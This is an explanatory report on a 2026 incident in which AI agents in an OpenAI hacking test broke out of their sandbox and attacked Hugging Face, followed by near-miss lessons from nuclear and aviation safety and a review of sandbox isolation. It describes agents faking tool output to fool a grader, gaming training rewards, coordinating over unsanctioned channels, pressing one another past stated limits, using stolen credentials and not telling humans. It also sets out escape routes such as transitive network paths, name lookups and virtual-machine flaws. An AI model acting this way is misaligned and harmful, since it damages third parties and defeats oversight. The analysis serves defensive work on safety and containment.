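The agents' tampering with their own records is more worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading those records. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and about 7% of the records contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. All the faked results the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. But people read the same records, so the same technique could deceive them too.

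### What training rewarded

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness in the testing set-up, used it to access the original library, and copied the library into its answer. The copy scored well, so training reinforced the behaviour.

A second agent had to publish a post on a local website and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, which also earned a reward. Nobody had asked either agent to attack anything, but both learned that getting past a technical limit can earn a reward.

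OpenAI then looked for a trend and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings in out-of-bounds ways during one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack. It shows the increase in a chart but gives no figures in the text. OpenAI had improved its detection methods using knowledge of what happened in July, which would make them better at finding such behavior at every stage of the run but would not by itself create a rise.

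It is harder to show that the rewards caused the rise. The agents were also becoming more capable during training, which could have led to more probing. OpenAI describes no comparison run in which this behavior went unrewarded. In its blog post, the company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

If OpenAI is right, this cause will be hard to remove with a single fix. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it cannot ensure every problem is solvable in the intended way. Cheating is also hard to define, because developers often want an agent to find a shortcut. Looking for an undocumented function when the documented one fails can be good engineering or cheating, depending on the task.

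### Contact with other agents

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It thinks some agents kept this habit in settings where the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent would leave a note somewhere shared, either as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and reply.

Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

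On the July message board, agents also took directions from one another. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI uses the case to show how one agent can manipulate another, since the agents did not reliably distrust goals from their peers.

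Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. A coordinating agent assigned others to find agents that were running out of time and recruit them as volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One volunteer tried to force its container to reset, and its run ended there. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have. But the group was poorly organised. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait, and by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the grader.

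This behaviour is easy to describe in more human terms than the evidence supports. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a personal blog post, agrees with Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of "agent civilizations" strongly anthropomorphises the agents. It objects to phrases such as "sacrificed themselves" and prefers the dry style of an air-crash report, which is good advice. The agents did use the word "sacrifice" in their messages, but many of those that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their chance of a pass, so they were giving up less than the word implies. One agent could still persuade another to do something that did not help with the second agent's own task, and this is what matters for containment.

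### Did the agents know?

Anthropic's models were often confused about whether their targets were real or permitted. OpenAI's agents had less excuse, because they had been told to use only one named flaw and that they would fail if they used anything else. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope and then continued. One noted that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

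A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, even though both were working from a machine that agents had broken into.

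None of the agents told a human. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a way to report, but that would help only with agents inclined to use it.

The examples are clear enough to rule out ignorance as a general explanation, but they don't establish how many agents knew they shouldn't act as they did. The investigators checked for awareness in samples of only 10 to 30 records, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour.

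Clearer instructions might still help, as an explicit prohibition did with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's agents had a rule about which flaw to use, which is not quite a rule against entering other companies' systems. But they understood what the rule implied and found reasons to ignore it.

### How serious a warning?

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, considers the attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Before the investigation, she assumed a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. Instead, she found hundreds of agents working together on projects that continued after individual runs ended.

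She compares the July attack with the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. She feels that the attack went more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. If agents made another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, they might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they will probably be capable of that within six months. The hidden agents could then interfere with monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain control as the company handed more of its work to AI. She doubts that another warning will be as clear, because later agents might conceal themselves better and companies might play down what they find.

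The first half of this argument is well supported, since the July attack was different in kind from an agent editing a test file. But "more than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance. Cotra is also extrapolating from ordinary cases to one that drew attention because it was extreme.

A hidden operation inside a company would require agents to deceive people for a long time, but these agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden what they did if they had focused on human investigators instead of the grader. The faked records give some support to that claim about their ability, but they do not show that agents would aim to deceive people over a long period.

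In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning an ordinary engineering problem with ordinary solutions. He complains that the technical report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning, although OpenAI's blog post quotes some.

Mowshowitz also rejects OpenAI's description of the attack as a rare combination of events. In his view, the contributing factors caused one another, and developers cannot fully avoid them. He thinks OpenAI's planned changes to training are necessary but aimed too narrowly at the symptoms seen in July.

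He is right that the factors were connected. An agent with a hopeless task and plenty of time is the most likely to look for help, so it makes little sense to treat the combination as luck.

Mowshowitz is less convincing on the word "prosaic", because a problem can be dangerous and still have ordinary causes. Rewarding the wrong behaviour is an old fault in machine learning, and developers have some idea how to correct it. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe conduct more consistently during training and to teach agents not to trust unverified messages from other agents. Mowshowitz will have been right to worry if OpenAI's next models behave well only in tests that resemble ExploitGym, but this ordinary approach will look much better if they also behave well in unfamiliar settings.

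### "They were told to hack"

OpenAI asked its agents to attack software, but their instructions allowed them to exploit only one flaw in one program. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI should not be surprised by the attacks. A better answer is that in May, agents on ordinary tasks were already trying to get round the limits on their internet access. The hacking test probably made the results worse, however, because nearly all the serious break-ins of 2026 happened in cybersecurity tests.

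A better objection is that the usual safeguards were missing. After the attack, OpenAI measured a hundredfold fall in compromised infrastructure when it used ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. In the same technical report, OpenAI also says the rate can fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. The baseline in the Codex comparison was the lighter, generic kind of prompt that OpenAI uses to test research models.

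This is evidence against the idea that the agents had a fixed drive to break out. If a different prompt and harness can remove nearly all of the behaviour, the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another. It also supports the blog post's subtitle, which calls the attack a "systems problem more than an alignment problem". Customers using these products with the standard protections should not expect their agents to act as OpenAI's did in July.

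But OpenAI describes the Codex results as "preliminary experiments", and the technical report gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs, so "can fall" may describe the best result rather than the usual one. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the fall. The difference matters because a prompt is easy to add to a test, while a harness that reviews or blocks actions may interfere with what the test is trying to measure.

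The report also doesn't say whether the new test included a message board. In July, contact with other agents changed what individual agents were willing to do. If the hundredfold reduction had applied to everyone who took part, there would have been 12 agents on the board instead of about 1,200, and seven attackers instead of 700. A group that small might have achieved nothing, but it took only one agent to start the board and only one to find and share the 14 Hugging Face credentials.

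Production safeguards are also often missing from training and testing, where most of the failures occurred. The hundredfold result shows that the company can make a released product safer, but an agent may spend weeks in training and testing before it is released.

### From these agents to the next ones

The July results come mainly from one research model, so its rates of misconduct should not be generalized to other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and another internal model also misbehaved that month, but all three models came from one company and may share much of their training.

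The pressures on the agents are more likely to carry over. Other developers also reward agents for finishing long tasks and cannot inspect every task for errors. A more capable agent under the same pressures would have more ways to act on them, but it might also be better at recognising that a task is broken, and training could teach it to stop when it does. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action less often than Mythos 5 did, which suggests that more capable agents need not behave worse.

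The effect of a prompt is even harder to predict for future models. July's agents could state a limit and then argue themselves into breaking it, and a more capable model may be better at finding such arguments. A developer that relies on the hundredfold reduction would need to measure it again for each new model, in runs as long as those in July and with other agents present.

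## How do other industries decide whether a near miss is a warning?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents held credentials that would have let them destroy or alter much of what Hugging Face stores, but they did not do so. An event that does little harm but could have done much more is a near miss. Near misses are hard to interpret because a mild outcome can mean either that the protections worked or that everyone was lucky. Operators of nuclear plants, spacecraft and airlines have faced this problem for decades, and the nuclear industry has the most exact method of dealing with it.

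### Scoring an event by what could have followed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reports of faults at nuclear plants to find accident precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that its staff estimate how likely the faults were to lead to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. An event that hurt nobody can therefore receive a high score.

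When an event could have started an accident, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, analysts treat that event as certain and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. When equipment was broken but was not needed, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was out of action. A result of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) generally makes the event a precursor. The NRC calls a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

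Suppose an event leaves two independent protections in place, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The chance that both fail is one in 10,000, so the event is an important precursor even if both protections worked. If one was out for repair, the chance rises to one in 100.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. A contractor screens the reports that plant operators must file and discards about 85% of them. For a detailed analysis, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match the event, then checks what else was out of service at the time. Simultaneous faults raise the event's score. OpenAI explained July's events as an outlier caused by a rare confluence, but an NRC analyst would treat a confluence as a sign of how little protection was left.

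The NRC also tries not to mistake luck for safety. A plant operator who wants credit for a way of recovering from the fault has to show that the equipment was in place, written procedures existed, the crew had trained in them and there was enough time. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama shows why. An engineer started it while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, and the crew cooled the reactor by other means. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that these means were improvised and nobody had tested them as thoroughly as safety equipment. The core was undamaged, but the NRC puts the probability of core damage at about 40%.

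### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators at Davis-Besse, a new reactor in Ohio. A relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. About 25 minutes later an operator realised the problem and closed a second valve behind it. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records only a few corrective actions. Staff monitored the system for further false signals, planned some extra alarms and installed a relay that had been missing from the valve's control circuit.

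These repairs were sensible, but they were all at Davis-Besse. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open in another reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that operators at Davis-Besse had also interfered with the emergency cooling. They avoided an accident partly because the reactor was running at only 9% power. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC had both investigated, but neither told other plants how to respond correctly. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned that the same event at full power might well have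 damaged the core. The precursor programme now routinely makes the kind of assessment he made informally.

The missing relay helped explain why the valve stuck, but operators elsewhere needed to know how to recognise a stuck valve and what to do about it. After the accident, a special inquiry for the NRC concluded that the whole industry had to evaluate its operating experience systematically. The NRC began the precursor programme that summer. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose was to assess the risk from all operating plants together rather than from individual ones.

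There is some evidence that the lesson spread. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida after a power failure that left about 70% of one set of instruments unreliable. This time the operator kept the emergency water running, correctly judging that there was too little information to justify stopping it, and the core survived. One case can't prove that better information made the difference, but it is the result we would hope for. Irregular's warnings to its other customers in late July 2026 were a similar improvement on what happened in 1977.

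### Foam on the space shuttle

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had been coming off since the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says that the part of the tank that this piece came from had shed foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

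The shuttle's design requirements did not allow these foam losses, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers at NASA, the US space agency, came to treat them as a maintenance job between flights rather than a danger to the crew. They kept flying after a significant strike months before the accident. They were also under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the board reports that they dismissed any suggestion that this would be difficult. Steven Wallace, one of the investigators, thought NASA might have developed a "success-based optimism" because no foam strike had ever led to catastrophe (Washington Times, 2003).

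The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this process in her study of the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after problems with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. She called it the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains the term as a gradual change in which people redefine an anomaly as normal, and notes that Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia board's chapter on the subject. This can happen without any reckless decision, because each safe flight becomes a reason to accept the same damage on the next.

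It can be reasonable to relax about an anomaly that turns out to be harmless, but NASA had let experience with foam loss take the place of understanding it. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off. NASA's record of foam losses was also incomplete. According to a board briefing published by SpaceRef, people who watched old footage more closely after the accident kept finding earlier losses from the same part of the tank.

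OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June looks a little like this, because responders accepted network scanning as normal for agents in a hacking test. But NASA had more than twenty years to get used to foam, while OpenAI's warnings built up over a few weeks. Another of Vaughan's ideas fits better: "structural secrecy", in which information does not pass between the layers of an organisation. For example, the people in charge of OpenAI's July repair did not know about the message board that colleagues had already seen.

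### Why lucky people take the risk again

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley describe an experiment in which participants evaluated a manager who had taken questionable shortcuts in preparing an unmanned spacecraft. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or had a near miss, surviving a serious problem only by good luck. Participants judged the manager in the near miss about as favourably as the one whose mission succeeded, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

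In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar conditions safely before were more willing to drive on, even though the researchers had told everyone the odds of damage and the earlier escapes did not change those odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses made the risk feel smaller to people who knew the odds.

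In later work with Matthew Cronin, the same researchers found that people's reactions to a near miss depend on how it is described. People tended to take more risk when they heard about a disaster that did not happen, but signs that it had nearly happened made them more careful. Both descriptions can be true of the same event. OpenAI's statement that July's attack had no effect on its customers' data encourages risk-taking, while the phrase "warning shot" encourages caution.

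The participants in these experiments made decisions on paper or in a game, and a security team dealing with real victims might be more careful. Still, the experiments suggest that people should judge a near miss by the decisions and protections that came before it, because knowing the outcome distorts judgement.

### How aviation collects its near misses

None of this helps if near misses stay hidden. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

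The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, controllers and others such a channel. They send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who filed them. If it learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean recent record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

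A voluntary reporting system cannot measure how often things go wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. It also depends on people noticing their own near misses, which participants in the Mars rover experiment were bad at. The NRC partly avoids both problems by making reports compulsory and having someone other than the plant's operator score them.

### Applying the method to Hugging Face

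Scoring the July attack first requires an equivalent of core damage, and AI has no agreed one. A reasonable choice would be agents destroying Hugging Face's data or tampering with the models and software that other people download from it. The table lists what stood between the attack and that outcome. It follows the NRC's rule of giving credit only to measures that were already in place.

| What stood in the way | What happened | Did it hold by design? |
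|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network controls | They blocked a direct connection, but agents found another route | No |
| Production safeguards and chain-of-thought monitoring | OpenAI did not use them in these tests | No |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Staff shut the agents out on 13 July, after the agents had gained administrator-level access | Partly, but late |
| Control of changes to code | An agent's proposed change never entered the company's software | Perhaps, if a review stopped it |
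| The end of many runs on 12 July | An unidentified process stopped them before OpenAI knew of the attack | No |
| The agents' aim | They wanted information about a test | No |

Hugging Face deserves credit for discovering the intrusion on its own, although its staff had to improvise part of the response. For more than a day before being shut out, the agents had enough access to do serious damage. The data escaped that damage mainly because the agents were pursuing a different goal.

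A probability would be misleading here because nobody has measured how often any of these protections fails against agents, but the NRC's method can still usefully rank the incidents. PyPI's security checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package, so a designed protection limited the harm. Anthropic worried less about its January case, but it looks worse by the NRC's standard because it ended when the model ran out of tokens, without any safety measure stopping it.

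### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a reactor pump, an agent can keep trying to get past a barrier that holds, and can look for a weaker one. The simple multiplication in the earlier example would therefore overstate the strength of two barriers against an agent. The NRC leaves this kind of problem out of its precursor programme by excluding security-related reports. Better evidence for sandboxes would come from letting capable agents attack each barrier under controlled conditions.

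A calculation that ignores the agent's persistence understates the risk, though, so if it already shows few protections left, the real situation is probably worse.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. The NRC's records show a clear fall in the rate of precursors from 1969 to 2023. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the July attack. A score based on one model could be out of date before analysts finish calculating it. The method is more useful for parts that last longer, such as a package service, a supplier's test environment or the rules for answering an alert. An analyst could keep the same gap in the model of the sandbox and rescore it for each new agent.

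The most serious objection is that we judge these warnings in hindsight. We remember Davis-Besse and the foam because disasters followed, and we forget the warnings that no disaster followed. Foam came off on more than a hundred shuttle flights that landed safely, so predicting a disaster after each one would have been wrong every time until 2003.

The NRC's own list is a good check on this because none of its 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002 damaged a core. (It leaves out the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did.) The estimated probabilities of core damage for the 57 events add up to about 1.1, so if the estimates are right, we should have expected about one of these events to damage a core. Two of them, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California, account for about two-thirds of that total. The NRC says its early calculations may have overestimated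 some risks.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored 10⁻³, the lowest value that qualifies as significant, and 47 of the 57 events scored higher. The NRC began scoring events only after Three Mile Island, but even an accurate score in 1977 would not have singled out the valve as the event to worry about.

So a precursor score is useful for deciding which events deserve attention, but it is a poor predictor of which warnings will come true. The NRC can tolerate many false alarms because most require only some analysis, and few precursors require every similar plant to shut down. A developer could likewise treat every sandbox failure that left few protections in place as a warning, share what it learned and check its other test environments, without stopping all its work each time.

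The fault at Davis-Besse was ordinary and local, and the plant's owners repaired it, but it was still a warning to every plant with a similar valve. In the same way, finding the faulty part of a sandbox shows us what to repair first, but we also need to know what would have stopped the agents if they had tried to do more.

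## How strongly should a test environment be isolated?

Every test environment shares something with the systems around it, and anything it shares is a possible way out. A container shares its host's kernel. A physically disconnected machine shares almost nothing, but it can't run many of the tests developers want. The table lists isolation measures from weakest to strongest, and testers normally add each measure to the ones above it.

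| Isolation | What it stops | What it costs | Tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a shared kernel | Accidents and simple untrusted programs | Very little | None, though it is a poor choice for agents skilled at hacking |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks through the host's kernel | More memory and slower starts | Some that need to run virtual machines of their own |
| Separate network without shared services | Escapes through another service | Staff must load every tool and file in advance | Live web research, and tasks whose needs nobody can predict |
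| Physically disconnected machines | All remote network routes | Dedicated hardware, with staff on site | Any test of a model that the testers can reach only online |

### How much a virtual machine helps

According to Cortex's *Sandboxing agents part 1*, containers suit trusted code but not code newly written by a language model. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced a benchmark for container escapes and found that leading models can identify and exploit weaknesses that researchers plant in containers.

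According to Cortex, a full virtual machine in the cloud takes tens of seconds to start and costs money while idle, whereas a stripped-down one starts in about an eighth of a second. The delay hardly matters in a test that lasts for days, but it does matter in training, where a model may attempt a huge number of short tasks.

Even a virtual machine may not contain an AI agent. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a tester at the security firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the tester would normally use as a sandbox, and it escaped three times. It first exploited recently published flaws in the host's kernel. After the tester updated the host, the model found published flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the packaged software, or that nobody had labelled as security problems. The tester then built the newest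 versions of the software from source, and the model found several previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

The experiment used one set-up on one developer's machine. The model had instructions to escape, so the experiment measures its ability to escape rather than its inclination. The virtual machine also had features that a sandbox doesn't need. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the firm's warning that even a display gives an attacker more to exploit. In the comments, one reader reports that a maintainer of the virtual machine software traced one of the flaws to a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 need.

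Another reader quotes the firm's result for Firecracker, a small virtual machine program built for security. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, although the firm thinks it might have with more time. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* says the firm recommends specialised systems of this kind, along with faster patching. The third escape shows that patching has limits, so removing unneeded features seems more worthwhile.

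A strong machine boundary also protects only the tester's own systems if the agents have open internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* notes that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems in AISI's July test. But the agents had an open internet connection, so the virtual machines did not protect the people they targeted.

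NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires control of outbound connections but only recommends a separate kernel. NVIDIA was thinking of coding agents that outsiders trick with hidden instructions, not of agents that break out by themselves. But July's events support the same priorities, because OpenAI's network controls still held after an agent had taken over its virtual machine, and the agent needed the package service to get out.

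Physically disconnecting the laboratory would remove that kind of route altogether, but outside testers usually reach a commercial model over the internet. A disconnected laboratory would need its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and enough hardware to run them. Developers guard those weights closely. If the testers keep a link to the model instead, the laboratory is no longer disconnected, and staff have to secure that link like any other.

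### Why "no internet access" can be untrue

A sandbox is cut off from the internet only if everything it can reach is also cut off. Suppose an agent is allowed to contact one internal translation service, and that service can download documents from any web address. The agent's machine has no direct internet connection, but the agent can still read a web page by asking the service to translate it. The agent may also be able to send information out by including it in a web address that it asks the service to fetch.

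OpenAI calls such routes "transitive". To find them, an engineer has to follow every chain of connections to its end, including connections that start at services other teams run. The list of addresses that the sandbox itself may contact shows only the first connection in each chain.

An agent can find such a route naturally while doing an assigned task. Willison writes that in August he asked Claude Fable 5 to test a sandbox product that needed to run a virtual machine. Claude was already inside a virtual machine that didn't allow another within it. It noticed that GitHub's computers could run one, so it wrote a temporary job to run the tests there, collected the results and deleted the job. Willison called this creative, and it did no harm, but access to a code-sharing site had also given the agent the use of other computers.

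Name lookups are another easily forgotten route out of a sandbox. Check Point found this weakness in ChatGPT's sandbox. Green notes that the OpenAI agent that got past an internet restriction in September used name lookups to reach a remote chatbot.

The most reliable solution is for staff to copy what the agents need onto a server and then disconnect the server from everything else. This works for a fixed set of software packages but works badly for open-ended research, because nobody knows beforehand which pages an agent will need.

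A weaker solution is to check what each request does as well as where it is going. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork this way. Its proxy, a program that relays requests, now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so an agent can no longer upload files with an attacker's key. Willison describes sandboxes that also use a proxy to protect credentials. Code inside the sandbox gets only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key when a request goes to an approved address.

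However, the proxy becomes one more thing to attack. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, but a proxy it wrote itself failed.

### What three layers are worth

Any barrier may fail, so security engineers use several, an approach they call defence in depth. If three barriers each fail once in every 100 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100).

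If every failure has the same cause, such as an administrator's password that opens all three layers, the layers fail together and the risk is back to one in 100.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. If a shared fault causes one in ten of each layer's failures, all three layers will fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. A fourth or fifth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, so it is usually better to look for the shared fault than to add another layer.

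Anthropic, for example, describes six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Four depend on the kernel inside that machine, so an agent with full control of the kernel could defeat all four at once. The other two work from outside and would survive. If each of the six failed independently once in 100 attempts, all six would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If the agent had already taken over the inner kernel, only the outer two would remain, and they would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Anthropic knows this and relies mainly on those two.

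The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if an agent has to get through all three layers in a single attempt. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". The agents in July instead got past one control, kept what they had gained, and shared it with others. An agent that can keep its progress needs an average of 100 attempts for each layer, or 300 in total.

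Layers of isolation are therefore far more useful when testers can undo an agent's progress. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the firm's recommendations, which include limiting how long agents can work and using a clean environment each time. A clean environment helps only if the agent's progress isn't saved elsewhere, as it was in OpenAI's message board and stored files.

### OpenAI's new design

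The security part of OpenAI's August plan lists its measures under "Changes made", but the text below shows that many were unfinished.

| Part of the design | What OpenAI says is in place | What OpenAI says is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a virtual machine | Extra sensors on the host computers |
| Network | Two separate layers of control, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster | Narrowing outbound access to approved destinations across its research clusters |
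| Supporting services | The package service is gone from the research sandboxes | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
| Testing of boundaries | A security review in which OpenAI's own models searched for flaws | Tools for regular automated tests, and later continuous attacks by agents |

High-risk work is no longer allowed to connect to the internet, either directly or through other systems, except through a controlled cache when the work needs it. Other research may use the cache to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

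The two network layers are an improvement if they fail for different reasons, so that, for example, a wrong setting at the sandbox does not also open the outer boundary. But they offer little protection against a service that both permit, because requests to it pass through both layers as intended. The work on supporting services may therefore matter most, and it was among the unfinished parts. The cache deserves particular attention because agents used its predecessor in May to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

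The plan gives no completion dates, so September's failure is weak evidence about the finished design. The failure does show that OpenAI's training environment still had a route out two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Sandboxes need regular testing because their boundaries change. OpenAI points out that gaps can open through human error, or through several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks. A weak test can miss these gaps. The three attempts to get out through the rebuilt package service on 6 July failed, which would have looked like a pass, but agents got out again shortly afterwards. Attempts by a capable agent are more informative, provided that the agent is at least as skilled as the ones the sandbox will hold and has as much time.

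### Is there a standard for sandboxes?

Developers do not yet have an agreed standard for how strong a test sandbox must be. On 12 October 2026, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it was not seeking to impose requirements.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August while it prepares formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends that higher-risk uses run in a robust sandbox that blocks every network connection unless someone has allowed it. It also advises organisations to separate the place where an agent acts from its supporting services and from the computers that run the model. This advice is sound and would have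 addressed the main weakness in OpenAI's sandbox, but it does not include a way to measure whether a sandbox is good enough. Australia's government has also published *Securing AI testing environments*, so the subject is beginning to get separate attention.

Two better-known frameworks address different questions. TechRadar's contributor explains that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers how an organisation manages risk, not how strong a particular boundary is. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. A developer could keep its weights extremely secure and still let an agent attack other companies, because the agent doesn't need to steal its own weights to do so.

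The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy of March 2026 comes closest to what a tester needs. Its seven layers cover:

- separation from the host computer
- limits on memory and other resources
- access to files
- network connections
- credentials
- control over destructive or unauthorised actions
- logging

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no protection, and 4 means the item being protected is not in the sandbox at all. At 2, an operator can still change the rule, while at 3 the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in force.

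*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, warns that the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives "a false sense of security". For example, it gives E2B, a commercial sandbox, 4 for separation from the host, 2 for its network and 1 for credentials, a difference that an overall grade would hide.

The scheme has weaknesses as a standard, however. It counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. TechRadar's contributor gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which would have met the network requirement, yet agents got through it. When two products work together, the scheme takes the higher score for each layer, even if one fault could defeat both. Most of the published scores also come from product documentation rather than tests.

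A useful standard would have to add evidence from attacks. For instance, it could require testers to state which agent tried to break out, for how long, and with what result. Testers would need to repeat these attacks regularly, because newer agents may escape a sandbox that held older ones. The taxonomy already provides a good list of what to test.

### Checking a supplier

A developer that hires an outside firm still has to know whether the firm's sandbox works. After the failures at Irregular, OpenAI relayed the firm's assurance that the problems were no longer active (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026).

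Before a batch of tests begins, the developer's own staff could run the most useful check, a program inside the supplier's sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses, including through name lookups and any permitted services. They could also compare the written list of open connections with the agent's prompt. Either check would take little of the two or three days that Irregular usually has for a round of tests.

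Such a check finds a connection that someone has left open, but it would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. For the most dangerous tests, a developer should therefore also want the results of a serious attempt to break out of the environment.

Accreditation could spare each customer from repeating this work. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body, has launched a standard under which firms that test the security of AI systems have their abilities independently assessed. The standard is meant to show buyers that a firm has the right expertise and methods. But a firm can be expert at finding flaws in AI systems and still connect its own test environment to the internet by mistake, so accreditation would help here only if the assessors also inspected the sandboxes.

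When four large developers share a supplier, one good inspection protects all four. But if the inspection misses a mistake, all four could be affected, because each might have skipped the checks that could have caught it.

### When sandboxed agents pass messages

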